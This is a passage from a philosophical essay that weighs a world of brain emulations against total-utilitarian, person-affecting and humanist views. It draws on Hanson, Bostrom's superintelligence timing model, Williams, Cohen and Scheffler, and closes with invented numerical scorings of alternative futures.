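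Theft is a more serious worry. In a 1994 article, Hanson considers whether ems might refuse to repay their loans and seize everyone else's capital. He compares this to short people rising up one night to kill all the tall people. Plenty of groups could do something like this if they coordinated, but they rarely try. Short people have tall friends, and they know that if they kill the tall people tonight, blond people might be next. Hanson adds that violence is much more common between groups that live apart, such as neighboring nations or slaves and their owners, so he recommends integrating ems as fully as possible and warns against treating them as property or taxing them especially heavily.

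This advice makes the compensation plan harder to carry out. Light taxes on ems may not raise enough to support the humans who own nothing, while heavy taxes would give ems a reason to revolt. Integration would also be difficult, because a typical em would run at such a different speed from a human that the two could hardly hold a conversation, let alone become friends. By Hanson's own account of when groups fight, fast ems and biological humans look like a dangerous combination. However, Hanson noted in the comments under Grace's post that rich people have felt safe among the poor through most of history.

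The greatest benefit an em world could offer existing people may be a longer life. Hanson wrote that someone who uploaded and resisted copying could become effectively immortal, since a backup could replace a destroyed brain and body. This would benefit people alive today only if the em is the person who was scanned, which philosophers dispute. If it is, the gain could far exceed any loss in wages.

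### Why this view favors speed

Bostrom pointed out in 2003 that longer lives would change what a person-affecting utilitarian should want from technology. If nobody alive today will survive long enough to benefit from space colonization, human extinction would cut an average of perhaps 40 years from each existing life. That would be a very large disaster, but Bostrom put it in the same broad range as world poverty, hunger and disease, so a person-affecting utilitarian would treat preventing it as one important cause among several.

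However, Bostrom thought it would be overconfident to put the chance of some current people surviving that long below, say, 1%, because technological forecasts are so often wrong. Those who survived might have billions of years of subjective experience with greatly expanded abilities. It isn't obvious that anyone could make use of that much, and Bostrom remarks that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically happier than many people with far less money. But future technology might turn resources into welfare more effectively than anything the rich can buy today. If so, even a small chance of such a life could matter more to existing people than the 40 years they already expect.

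People already alive can benefit from uploading only if they live until the technology arrives. A total utilitarian can accept a long delay in exchange for a slightly safer transition, because it doesn't matter to them which people benefit. On a person-affecting view, delay is bad because people die of old age while they wait. Bostrom concluded that a person-affecting utilitarian must weigh those deaths against the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone, and should emphasize speed more than a total utilitarian would.

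### Betting 40 years against 1,400

More than twenty years later, Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) put numbers on this trade-off for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. The paper considers only the interests of people who already exist. Its central comparison is with a patient who might die in heart surgery but will die of severe heart disease without it.

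In the simplest model, the choice is to launch superintelligence now or never. Without it, Bostrom assumes that the average person has about 40 years left, which is global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30), rounded. With it, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That risk is around 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years (1 ÷ 0.0007). IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026) reported the figure as 1,200 to 1,400 years and called it theoretical. The figure is a conversion from today's death rates, and Bostrom does not show that such medicine is possible.

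Let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

With a 97% risk of death, a 3% chance of living another 1,400 years gives an average of 42 years, slightly more than the 40 that people would otherwise have. The break-even risk depends heavily on how long people who survived would live. If superintelligence raised their remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

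Real decisions also involve timing, since researchers might make the technology safer while everyone waits. In the next model, 2.5% of people die of ordinary causes each year until the launch, and the risk from launching falls by a fixed percentage each year. If it falls by 5% a year, Bostrom's formula implies that the best time to launch is when the risk reaches about 32%. Another year of safety work saves more expected life than people lose by waiting only while the risk is above that level. The best wait is therefore about nine years if the risk starts at 50%, and if it starts at 20%, it is best to launch immediately.

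In this model, when the risk is already low, cutting it by one percentage point is worth a delay of about five months, compared with 10 million years or more on the total view in *Astronomical Waste*.

Two refinements to the model usually lengthen the best wait before launch. Bostrom lets each extra year of life count for less than the one before, because few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying on the spot. He also tries discounting the future by 3% a year, though this can shorten the wait if life after the launch would be much better than life now. In his more elaborate models, safety research becomes much more productive once the system exists, so developers should quickly get to the point where they could launch, then pause for a few months or years before doing so. People who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch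 than people who are young and comfortable.

Bostrom's paper does not show whether an em world would be good, even on a person-affecting view, because he sets aside digital minds with moral status as an "arcane" consideration. He mentions uploading only as a way that lives could be extended well beyond 1,400 years.

Still, the same arithmetic shows that an em transition would have to extend people's lives to be worth a large risk of death to them. For Bostrom's poor rentiers, who can't afford the available anti-aging medicine, life expectancy stays at 40 years and the break-even risk is zero. If 10% of people get the treatment, average life expectancy rises to 176 years, and the break-even risk is 1 − 40/176, or 77%. But the other 90% would be accepting a 77% chance of death with no gain in life expectancy. The average is a good guide only if nearly everyone benefits, and that depends on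 the same property rights, taxes and politics as their income does.

### Objections to the bet

Some readers found a disturbing implication in a footnote to the paper, where Bostrom writes that the risk could stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies, as well as for the chance that everyone does. Suppose there are two deals. In the first, there is a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives for 1,400 years. In the second, 97% of people, chosen at random, are certain to die, and the rest live for 1,400 years. Each person's life expectancy is the same in both, so both are acceptable under the simple model. Most people would find the second deal monstrous, but anyone who cares even slightly about later generations should think the first is worse, because the second leaves survivors who can rebuild.

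Bostrom replied in an online discussion of the paper that the simple model was meant to show only that life expectancy rises at any risk up to 97%, not that such a risk is acceptable, and that the later models take more into account. He also said that killing a random part of the population might be wrong in a way that letting technology advance is not, even if the expected results were the same. And a lottery gives everyone an equal chance but leads to very unequal outcomes, which some people care about.

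These replies give good reasons to object more strongly to the lottery, but they don't address the risk that everyone dies. The later models also don't count future generations, and launching can be the best choice under them even with a 32% chance that everyone dies. Someone who rejects that result has to appeal to something the models leave out, such as the value of humanity's future or people's right not to have others gamble with their lives.

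In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström says that he cares about future generations, and he complains that a calculation limited to the welfare of living people ignores what many of those people want. He does not expect an average person to accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. One could reply that people are confused about their own interests, but he regards imposing such a gamble on them for their own good as unacceptable paternalism.

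Häggström would not require everyone on Earth to consent, since that would amount to a ban, but he thinks it is reasonable to ask for the support of a solid majority of the world's population. He criticizes Bostrom for saying nothing about consent. The same demand applies to an em economy, where Hanson's lawyer agrees to be copied but nobody asks the people whose wages her copies will destroy.

Häggström also suspects that the paper's stated limits work as a "deniability clause". If someone objects that its advice is reckless, Bostrom can say that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Bostrom said something close to this online. He wrote that he would not endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered, but that it might be part of a more plausible view, and that philosophers commonly work out the consequences of positions they don't hold. The paper also states that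 its analysis does not on its own imply any particular policy. These points are a fair defense of the exercise, but the paper ends with practical advice to move quickly toward advanced AI and be ready to slow down near the end, which a reader could easily take as a recommendation.

### Later generations

If everyone became infertile tomorrow but otherwise lived a long and happy life, humanity would die out without anyone dying early. Most people would call this a catastrophe. On a view that counts only the welfare of existing people, it would be bad only to the extent that it made their lives worse, for example by disappointing those who wanted children.

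The person-affecting view gives a very different answer to Caplan's question about an em world in which humans die out within a year. Eight billion people would each lose about 40 years, or 320 billion years of life in all, and no number of happy ems would make up for it. So a person-affecting thinker can agree with Caplan that this would be a terrible disaster. But if the same eight billion lived out their lives comfortably as rentiers, had no children and left the world to the ems, there would be little to regret on this view. Someone who fears the loss of humanity, and not only the deaths of today's humans, will think this view leaves out the main concern.

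The asymmetry creates another problem because it counts miserable future lives against an outcome but never counts happy ones in its favor. An empty future is then better than one containing a single miserable person and a trillion happy ones, unless existing people have enough at stake to outweigh that person's misery. Almost any large population will include some lives that are not worth living, so both the em world and the ordinary continuation of the human race do badly by this standard.

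Defenders of the view can amend it in several ways. Wide views like Meacham's imply that it is wrong to leave a worse world to whoever comes next when we could leave a better one. But they don't imply that it is good for there to be future people at all, so they can't explain why extinction would be a loss.

A more direct amendment gives later generations some independent weight, and even a small amount changes the results a great deal. In the case where the launch risk starts at 50%, the nine-year wait gives existing people a life expectancy of roughly 774 years. If they were willing to give up a tenth of that for later generations, they could wait about 22 years, and the risk at launch would be about 16% instead of 32%. This may be closer to how most people think than either pure view, though it leaves open how large the sacrifice should be.

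One can also consider only existing people but take a broader view of what is good for them. Many parents want their grandchildren to flourish, and many people want their country, their language or the human race to outlast them. If a person's life goes worse when such hopes fail, then extinction harms people who are alive today, even if they never find out. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom allows for concern about relatives, but only living ones, and he expects it to make little difference overall because people also want to save their parents and grandparents. If hopes about the distant future count too, whether an em world is good for existing people depends on what they hope for. Someone who thinks of ems as humanity's descendants might be glad to leave the world to them, but someone who wants human children to inherit it would be worse off in an em world without any, however rich that world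 made them.

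## The humanist view: humanity and the goods of a human life

Someone might want human children to inherit the world for several reasons. They might be loyal to the human species, much as people are loyal to a family or a country. They might believe that certain goods, such as raising children or having time to daydream, matter beyond the welfare they add to a life. Or they might value the way people live now and want it to continue even if something better could replace it. People often hold all three views, but the views lead to different conclusions about ems. Loyalty to the human species does not extend to ems, however well they live. On the other two views, an em civilization could have much of what matters, as long as it kept the goods those views value.

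Caplan leans toward loyalty to biological humans. Early in his book, Hanson tells readers who can't see the point of envisioning their descendants' lives that they should stop reading. In another Econlib (2016) post, Caplan objected that his own descendants, and almost everyone else's, are biological humans, whereas the descendants Hanson describes are ems. He thought that counting ems as our descendants was a philosophical position that social science could not support, and that a neutral author would have given humans and ems half the book each.

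### Loyalty to humankind

The British philosopher Bernard Williams defended this kind of loyalty in a late lecture, *The Human Prejudice*. He held that humans are important to humans, though not to the universe, because there is no cosmic point of view from which anything could be important or unimportant. When people hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, they send help without first asking how intelligent or self-aware the victims are. For Williams, "it's a human being" is already a reason to act and needs no further reason behind it.

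Williams's main opponent is the utilitarian Peter Singer, who thinks that killing a human is usually worse than killing an animal because of traits like self-awareness and rationality. Williams asks why those traits should count if being human does not. If they count because we value them, then being human can count for the same reason, since we value that too. Singer could reply that the universe is simply better for containing these traits, but that again relies on the cosmic point of view.

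Singer would answer that what ultimately matters is suffering, whoever suffers. Williams asks the reader to imagine really taking in all the suffering in the world, as vividly as one's own. He thinks this would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone who acted on it would destroy the planet if they could. He concludes that caring more about some creatures than others is a condition of our sanity. (A total utilitarian could reply that the observer should take in all the happiness too.)

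Williams then imagines benevolent, reasonable aliens who are much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They want to rid us, painlessly, of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities, and they might even conclude that things will never improve in this part of the universe until we are gone. Humans who accept only principles they share with the aliens may have no grounds for refusing, since their reluctance could be one more self-serving prejudice. Williams says the only question then is "Which side are you on?" His story resembles the utilitarian case for letting humanity perish so that super-beneficiaries can have its resources, which a human can reject out of loyalty to humanity without disputing the utilitarian's calculations.

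The philosopher Nicholas Agar makes a related argument in *Humanity's End* (2010), which opposes giving people abilities far beyond any that humans have had. He argues that value is partly relative to species, so experiences that humans rightly treasure might be worth nothing to posthumans. Humans could then have good reasons not to create posthumans, even if posthuman lives would be wonderful by posthuman standards. These reasons seem stronger against minds designed for bliss than against Hanson's ems, who are psychologically human. But an em who splits into a thousand copies every morning may not value a single continuous life as humans do.

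By "human being" Williams means an animal of our species, which an em is not. Someone loyal to humankind in this sense would judge an em world by what happened to biological humans, because even trillions of happy ems would not replace humanity. If biological humans lived on as wealthy rentiers, this person might have little to complain about. If they died out, nothing the ems achieved could make up for the loss, a conclusion close to Caplan's.

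### The comparison with racism

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky defend "substrate non-discrimination", the principle that what a mind is made of does not in itself affect its moral status. They argue that rejecting it would be similar to racism, because the material of a brain matters no more than skin color.

A loyal humanist can accept this principle. A mother who saves her own child before a stranger's need not think the stranger's child has a lower moral status, because she can be acting on her special relationship with her own. But a racist could claim a special relationship with his own race, so the humanist still has to explain why loyalty to a species is more acceptable.

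Williams answers that racism and favoring humans work differently. Racists rarely thought that "because he's white" was enough of a reason. When they had to justify themselves, they made false claims about the intelligence or character of other races. People who favor humans usually offer no such pretext. Julian Savulescu, a bioethicist, objects that this difference is an accident. A racist could treat race as a basic reason that needs no defense, and a humanist could offer bad excuses, such as that only humans have souls. Grau (2016) replies in *A Sensible Speciesism?* that Williams was describing how these attitudes have actually worked, and that a contingent fact about us can still be a deep one. But Williams admits that favoring humans could still be a prejudice, and that the difference may only show that the prejudice is deep.

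Williams also points out that animals cannot ask us to justify how we treat them. Oppressed groups of humans can come to speak for themselves, but animals never will, so the only question about them is how we should treat them. A white man who thought the only question about black people was how white people should treat them would already be prejudiced.

This is a good reason to distinguish animals from oppressed humans, but it groups ems with the humans. Ems could argue, organize and demand reasons, and some would remember growing up in human families. Williams accepts something similar about his aliens when he says that anyone who thought it was just a question of how we should treat them would have seriously underestimated the problem. So his defense of favoring humans over animals does not easily extend to favoring humans over ems.

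Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, test the burning building with three variations:

- If the humans inside are permanently unconscious, the case for sending every available rescuer is much weaker.
- If one room holds a permanently unconscious human and another holds a benevolent alien with all the mental capacities of a person, the rescuer should save the alien.
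- If both are persons and one is human, the rescuer may plausibly choose the human.

They conclude that partiality for humanity might be reasonable, but would be weak and would apply only after we had met our stronger duties to all persons. If ems are persons, a firefighter could save a human before an em, but a government could not treat trillions of ems as if their lives hardly mattered. Hanson's rating falls by only a tenth of a point when biological humans die out, which looks more like this weak partiality than like Williams's loyalty.

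Pugh and colleagues base the partiality on a biological and cultural history that humans share only with one another, and in which they developed the abilities that set them apart from other animals. The paper makes this argument tentatively and allows that the partiality could be mere bias. The argument also gives ems a stronger claim than a loyal humanist might want. An em made from a 40-year-old woman shares all of the human past up to the day of her scan, including 40 years that she remembers. If shared history justifies partiality toward her, it is hard to see why she should lose it by running on a chip.

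### Happy workers and the goods they lack

In *Book Review*, Scott Alexander objects to what the em economy would do to the minds in it. Hanson expects ems to enjoy working very long hours, because employers will copy the people who do. Alexander grants that a world where everyone is really happy working 18 hours a day is hard to fault on utilitarian grounds. But he notes that *Brave New World* also has low crime, plenty of food and full employment, and that people care about more than material security. He asks whether we can't at some point just say "I know my values are provincial and arbitrary, but they're *my* provincial arbitrary values", and he would make any sacrifice to defend them.

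He is impatient with people who approve of future values in advance on the grounds that their ancestors were wrong to fear modern ones. He thinks they picture only values slightly more progressive than their own. When a science-fiction story described a future where rape was legal, readers were furious with its author for even imagining it. He gives Hanson credit for describing a future that could upset even people who say value change doesn't worry them, but he isn't sure Hanson deserves credit for not being upset by it.

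Love and leisure usually make people happier, so a total utilitarian also has reasons to want them. But if an em lacks them, doesn't mind, and has welfare just as high, Alexander still sees a loss, while a total utilitarian who measures welfare by happiness sees none.

Alexander's larger fear comes from the philosopher Nick Land, who imagines an economy that grows for its own sake. Alexander's example is a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to help humanity, its workers support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and a customer drives her child to soccer practice. Alexander then imagines robots replacing the workers, algorithms replacing the inventor and the executive, and banks that lend only to increase their own value replacing the shareholders. The batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials to other companies. Every step is profitable,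 but the result is an enormous economy that grows forever without benefiting anyone. Alexander calls this the Ascended Economy, and he thinks the em world is an early stage of it. Instead of robots, the em world uses humans who have no biological bodies and neither the desire nor the ability to have children in the normal way.

He expects ems to lose much more. Hanson predicts that ems may suppress their sexuality with mental tweaks that work like castration, perhaps with an on-off switch, because sex takes time and attention. Alexander thinks this would happen almost at once, and that stimulants would be next. Their main drawbacks today are addiction and harm to health, which would hardly matter to a mind that has no body and can be reloaded from a backup. Employers could keep every worker permanently focused and unable to daydream. Worse, employers could gain control of their workers' reward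 centers, so that ems would never want to think about anything except their task.

Research on such tweaks would be fast, because scientists could run controlled trials on thousands of copies of one person. Even if 99% of people found a tweak horrifying, firms could copy the 1% who accepted it. Alexander expects that, if ems come at all, employers will drug and edit them until they would "no more fall in love than an automobile would eat hay". He sees almost no interesting difference between that world and the Ascended Economy, and he isn't sure what it would mean for such ems to be conscious.

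Even so, Alexander does not conclude that this would be the worst possible future. Humans could live in something like Amish enclaves on their investment income while the economy carried on around them. If the edited minds felt nothing, or felt constant pleasure, he could write them off as morally neutral, and he calls this result much better than we have any right to expect. So in his view, a good deal depends on whether some humans can go on living as humans.

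### Hanson's reply

Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em*, a post on Overcoming Bias. He thought Alexander valued leisure so highly that he could not see people focused on their work as human, conscious or morally important. Hanson found this ironic because Alexander had a demanding full-time job as a psychiatrist and also wrote long, careful essays on many subjects, so he could hardly have had much leisure. In Hanson's view, Alexander was the kind of person an em economy would want to copy, more or less unchanged. Many of the people we most respect are workaholics, and Hanson did not believe most of us would see ems like them as worthless.

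Hanson also doubted that Alexander would get more done by taking drugs to forget sex and stop his mind from wandering. Human habits evolved because they helped our ancestors compete, and he expected the em economy to repair and reuse them. Breaks make even highly motivated people more productive. A wandering mind notices hidden problems and opportunities. Workers who concentrate only on their tasks often lose out to others who build relationships and understand office politics, and love and sex help form those relationships.

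At least for the early em era, this is a serious answer to the prediction that editing would leave nothing human in ems. But it gives reason to expect these goods to last only while they add at least as much to an em's output as they take away. In the book, Hanson estimates that performance drops by about 0.1% per minute of work and recovers by about 1% per minute of rest, so workers need breaks for roughly a tenth of the workday, or a little over an hour in a 12-hour day. Many spurs would get less, since they can end before they need a break.

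Competition could also change ems sooner than Hanson suggests. A reader pointed out under his post that one slightly improved em could take over a whole industry. If an edited em did the same work with 10% less computing power, its developers could charge 5% of its wages for the license, and employers would still have reason to switch. With that much money at stake, many people would look for parts of the mind that workers can do without. Alexander may work as hard as an em, but he chooses what to write about. Another reader asked whether ems would have any time for projects that nobody would buy.

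Caplan thinks no editing would be necessary. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, he predicts that employers would choose robot-like humans to emulate, and he calls it silly to talk about ems' love lives.

Children look like the hardest good to keep, because copying a trained adult is much cheaper than raising a new mind. Bodily life is easier to keep in some form, since an em can have a virtual or robotic body, though someone who values being an animal among other animals would not accept the substitute. An em society that wanted children and leisure could afford both only if it restrained the competition that makes ems poor.

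Hanson concedes that he cannot offer long-term assurances and that it is reasonable to worry about what we would lose. In *On Disowning Descendants* (Overcoming Bias, January 2015 or earlier), he had already advised people who dislike his scenario. Parents sometimes disown a child for refusing to fight in a war or for working for a cigarette company. Hanson says they should first study the child's life and ask whether patriotism or opposition to smoking is one of their core values or an opinion they picked up in support of something deeper. Foragers often despised the ways of farmers, and farmers those of industrial society. He asks readers to look at the em era as its typical residents would, see what they are proud of and listen to their criticisms of us. If people still want to disown their descendants after that, he "cannot confidently say" that they are wrong.

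The advice is sensible, but the ems' opinions would not settle the matter, since the economy selects for people who like work. If employers controlled the ems' reward centers, the ems' enthusiasm would be no evidence that they had lost nothing.

### Keeping what already exists

In Hanson's history of foragers and farmers, each transition ended a way of life that people loved, but most of us do not regret those transitions. Does that mean people today have no good reason to resist the next one?

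In *Rescuing conservatism*, G. A. Cohen (2011) argues for a bias toward keeping valuable things, even when something more valuable could replace them. Suppose we have one thing worth 5 units. We could add another thing worth 5, or destroy the original to make something worth 10. Either way we end up with 10, so someone who only wants to maximize value would be indifferent, but Cohen thinks we have a reason to keep the original and add to it.

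Pugh and colleagues illustrate this with the Great Pyramid. If builders could replace it with a grander one, we might rightly refuse, because we value this pyramid and not just the amount of beauty in it. People also value some things because of a personal connection to them. A family might keep a worn-out dining table because of the memorable conversations they have had around it. Cohen sees both kinds of reason for preserving human beings. They are valuable creatures of a particular kind, and "they are us". He would not even want to remove all our bad traits, such as envy, partly because they belong to the package we cherish.

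Cohen allows that enough new value can outweigh this bias and justify a replacement, but he thinks it is then fitting to mourn what we lost as well as celebrate what we gained. On this view, an em world could be an improvement and still involve a loss. Hanson's history also does not refute people who resist the em world, because on this view foragers had reason to protect their way of life, we have reason to protect ours, and ems would one day have reason to protect theirs.

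Critics suspect this is just status quo bias, a preference for whatever we happen to have. Even if it is more than that, it may not count against every kind of em. *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) argues that Cohen's view may support technologies that preserve what is valuable in people. Life extension is one example, because aging destroys abilities we care about. An em who keeps her memories, friends and sense of humor might count as preserving something human, but one whose employer has edited out her capacity for love looks much more like the new pyramid.

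In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), Samuel Scheffler applies a similar conservatism to the human future. He argues that our existing attachments give us strong reasons to want the chain of human generations to continue and flourish, apart from any duty to increase the total good. Hilary Greaves sets out four kinds of reason in her review. Many people love humanity and would be distressed to see it destroyed. They value things like beautiful singing, close friendship and funny jokes, which would disappear along with humanity. Many of their own projects depend for their value on people who will live later. Finally, Scheffler sees a kind of reciprocity between us and future generations, because the value of our lives depends on them and their lives depend on us.

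The humanist view explains better than the person-affecting view why universal infertility would be a catastrophe even if nobody died early. A great deal that people care about would still end.

According to Bioethics Today's *The Importance of the Collective Afterlife for Human Values*, Scheffler considers whether caregiver robots would be good enough successors to humanity and doesn't think they would. Ems are much closer to us than those robots. They could sing, tell jokes and remember their grandparents. Their arrival would affect human projects differently. A cancer researcher's discoveries would be useless to minds without cells, but a novelist could have trillions of new readers if ems had time to read. The chain of human generations could continue as long as biological humans kept having children on the margins of the em world. It would be in danger if ems or later minds took their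 land and wealth.

Greaves doubts that Scheffler has found an alternative to the utilitarian account. To say that we love humanity mostly describes how we feel, and someone can still ask why we should. If the reason is that future people matter because their lives can be good, we are back with a broadly utilitarian view. If the reason is that our own lives feel more meaningful when someone comes after us, she finds it "somewhat grotesque" to give this much weight when the happiness of quadrillions is at stake. (Scheffler rejects that self-interested reading.)

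Her challenge is especially pressing with ems, because acting on our attachments could mean giving up trillions of good em lives. Cohen and Scheffler could answer that we don't usually need a further reason to care about what we love. But someone who grew up with em friends might love an em civilization as much as we love humanity.

### What people value in the future

Williams and Scheffler both start from what people already care about, so evidence about this bears directly on their arguments. Bain, Hornsey and colleagues, in *Collective futures* (2013), ran eight studies with 595 participants, who imagined society in 2050 after some change. In the first three studies, governments had limited climate change, relaxed abortion laws or legalized marijuana. In the other five, the power of various religious groups had grown. Participants rated how that society would differ from today's in its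 problems (such as crime), its development (such as technology), and the character and values of its people. Only ratings of benevolence, meaning how warm and moral people would be, consistently predicted whether participants supported or opposed the change now, across the different changes.

In *Choices*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, Hanson uses this study as one way to evaluate the em era. He reads it as showing that most people care little about the population, pleasure, wealth or freedom of a distant society, and mainly want its people to be honest, caring and friendly. He suspects that people think about the far future abstractly, and that such thinking partly serves to make a good impression on others. Praising kindness would do this by showing that we respect the usual social norms.

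If Hanson's reading is right, most of the public would care little about the trillions of happy lives that impress a total utilitarian, or about ems being poor. They would care more about whether ems are kind. Ems with ordinary human minds could be as kind as anyone, though Alexander's edited workers probably would not be. But the study is weak evidence about ems, because it had only about 74 participants for each experiment and the futures they imagined were all full of ordinary humans. People may also expect a society to be kinder because they already support the change that leads to it.

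Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues studied attitudes to uploading itself in *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (2018), running four studies, including a pilot, with 952 participants. People who were more sensitive to sexual disgust, or who cared more about moral purity, condemned uploading more strongly. People who knew and enjoyed science fiction were more likely to approve. Religious people were less approving in an American sample but not in a Finnish one. Older people condemned uploading more than younger people did, according to passages from the paper in *Study on what makes people approve or condemn mind upload*. The researchers connect this age difference to younger people growing up with films and books about the idea. If they are right, attitudes could soften as more people become familiar with it.

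In a later survey of 1,007 English-speaking adults, *The dark path to eternal life* (2021), Laakasuo and colleagues found that people who scored higher on Machiavellianism, a tendency to be callous and manipulative, viewed uploading more favorably. Neuroscience News' *Machiavellianism Predicts Approval of Mind Upload Technology* reports that utilitarian moral attitudes partly accounted for this link, and that psychopathy showed no such association. The researchers were interested in the safety problem that the first people to upload might be the ones most willing to abuse the technology.

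These studies are about uploading as a technology, and someone could approve of it for a dying friend but still dread an economy of trillions of copies. The findings are also easy to misuse in an argument about values. A utilitarian could cite the disgust findings to dismiss humanists as squeamish, and a humanist could cite the Machiavellianism findings to dismiss utilitarians as callous. But being squeamish or callous doesn't make someone wrong about what is worth keeping or whether ems matter.

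## One emulation world scored three ways, and when a score counts as catastrophe

People who disagree about the em world often differ both in which futures they compare and in whose lives they count. A worked example separates these two differences. Its numbers are invented, since nobody knows how many ems there would be or how good their lives would be. The unit is one year of ordinary good human life, so an em year at quality 0.1 is worth a tenth of that, or about 36 good days.

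| Future | People alive now | Later biological humans | Ems |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: no ems | 8 billion, 40 years each | 100 billion, 70 years each | None |
| B: ems who respect human property | 8 billion, 150 years each | 10 billion, 70 years each | 10 trillion, 20 subjective years each at quality 0.1 |
| C: as B, but biological humans die out after a year | 8 billion, 1 year each | None | The same as in B |

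The total for B, for example, is:

(8 billion × 150) + (10 billion × 70) + (10 trillion × 20 × 0.1) = 1.2 + 0.7 + 20 = 21.9 trillion good years

The next table scores each future in trillions of good years, depending on whose years count.

| Whose years count | A | B | C | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's (total view) | 7.32 | 21.9 | 20.0 | B, C, A |
| Those of people alive now (simplest person-affecting view) | 0.32 | 1.2 | 0.008 | B, A, C |
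| Those of biological humans (a rough humanist view) | 7.32 | 1.9 | 0.008 | A, B, C |

The total view ranks the three futures in the same order as Hanson ranked similar ones on Econlib. All three scores put B above C, because both futures have the same ems but B has more human life. The rankings differ only in the position of A, the world without ems, which comes last, second or first.

The humanist row represents its view least accurately of the three. It applies the total view but leaves out the ems, and many humanists would not add up lives at all. Someone who mainly wants humanity to continue might rate A and B about equally, since biological humans live on in both, and treat C as a disaster far worse than either. Even so, the row captures loyal humanists' belief that 20 trillion good years of em life do not make up for the loss of human ones.

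### What would change the order

The total view's ranking depends mostly on how good em lives are. The ems live 200 trillion subjective years in total, so if q is the quality of an em year, B scores 1.9 + 200q and C scores 0.008 + 200q. B beats A if q is above about 0.027, which makes an em year worth about ten good human days. C beats A if q is above about 0.037, or a little over thirteen days.

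A total utilitarian can reach any of the three orders in the table by changing q alone:

- Above 0.037, the order is B, C, A.
- Between 0.027 and 0.037, it is B, A, C, the same as on the simplest person-affecting view.
- Below 0.027, it is A, B, C, the same as on the humanist view.

Someone who ranks a world without ems as best and a world of only ems as worst isn't necessarily loyal to humanity. They may be a total utilitarian who thinks em lives would be barely worth living.

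If em lives are slightly bad, at −0.1, then B scores −18.1 trillion and C scores −20.0 trillion. Both are worse than if everyone had died painlessly at the start, which would score zero. The drop from 0.1 to −0.1 is small for each em, and a little more pain or exhaustion every day might account for it. But it lowers the total by 40 trillion, more than five times the value of everything in A.

If we count only people alive now, nothing changes and B still comes first. But anyone who accepts the asymmetry, on which miserable new lives count against an outcome, must subtract the ems' misery, which lowers B to −18.8 trillion and puts A first. At this quality, the total view, the humanist score and the asymmetric person-affecting view all give the order A, B, C.

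For person-affecting thinkers, C also scores very differently if people upload before their bodies die. Suppose each of the 8 billion gets 100 good years as an em, and the upload is the same person who was scanned. C then scores about 0.8 trillion, and the order becomes B, C, A, which is Hanson's. The uploads need only 39 good years each to match A. If their lives were as poor as those of other ems, they would need 390 subjective years, which an em running a thousand times faster than a human would live through in less than five calendar months. Because only the average has to reach 39 good years, C would still score slightly higher than A if 40% of people uploaded and got 100 good years each while the rest died.

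Human property is safe in B, and people alive today live almost four times as long as in A. B's humanist score is low only because 10 billion humans are born later instead of 100 billion. If about 88 billion were born, B would overtake A. It isn't obvious which number is more realistic, since rich humans with secure property could have as many children as they liked. Counting ems as partly human could also change the order. If an em's good years count for at least 27% as much as a biological human's, B beats A, and at 37%, C does too.

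### Good compared with what?

To decide whether any of these futures is a catastrophe, we need a benchmark to compare it with. The rankings only compare the futures with one another, and they could all be terrible or all be wonderful.

A fourth future, D, is the same as B except that its ten trillion em lives are ten times better, which makes them as good as ordinary human lives. On the total view, D scores 201.9 trillion good years. The other two scores stay at 1.2 and 1.9 trillion because neither includes the ems.

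A total utilitarian can call B excellent because it has three times the value of A, the world without ems. They can also call it catastrophic, since it has only 11% of the value of D, the best em world available. These judgments don't contradict each other because they compare B with different worlds.

To see how much weight the 11% carries, it helps to think about gambles. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, measure the value of a future by the risk of near-term extinction that would be worth running to get it. One future is more than twice as good as another if a coin flip between it and extinction is better than having the other for certain. By this measure, a total utilitarian should think that a 12% chance of D and an 88% chance that everyone dies is better than a guarantee of B. Many people who are happy to call D ten times as good as B would hesitate to say that. (Moorhouse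 and MacAskill add that someone can think a gamble has the better prospects and still think it wrong to take, for example because it is wrong to run such large risks with other people's lives.)

The benchmark is also uncertain. If engineers can design minds whose lives are ten times as good as an ordinary human life, the same population would be worth about 2,000 trillion. D would then reach only 10% of the best available total, which is as disappointing as B was under the earlier benchmark. Shulman and Bostrom say that, on some views, failing to create super-beneficiaries would be an existential catastrophe. On those views, A, B and C would all be catastrophes, and D might be one too.

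Moorhouse and MacAskill define the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well they expect things could go. They call a future "near-best" if it has at least 90% of that value and "mostly-great" if it has at least 50%. If D is the best feasible future, B falls far short of both thresholds. They argue that such a shortfall would not be unusual, since the present is already a catastrophe on many moral views. Cosmopolitans point to the millions of children who die each year from easily preventable diseases, opponents of abortion to more than 70 million abortions a year, and socialists to extreme inequality. These critics think the world has lost a large part of the value it could have had, and they can think so without believing that extinction would be better. A total utilitarian who calls B a catastrophe means the same kind of loss.

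One can resist this conclusion by denying that value keeps growing in proportion to the number of good lives. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live freely and happily on a restored Earth or beyond it. Few people would trade a guarantee of that world for a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. This suggests that value has an upper limit. A bounded total view still adds up everyone's welfare, but then feeds the sum into a function that rises more and more slowly towards a ceiling:

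V = f(w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

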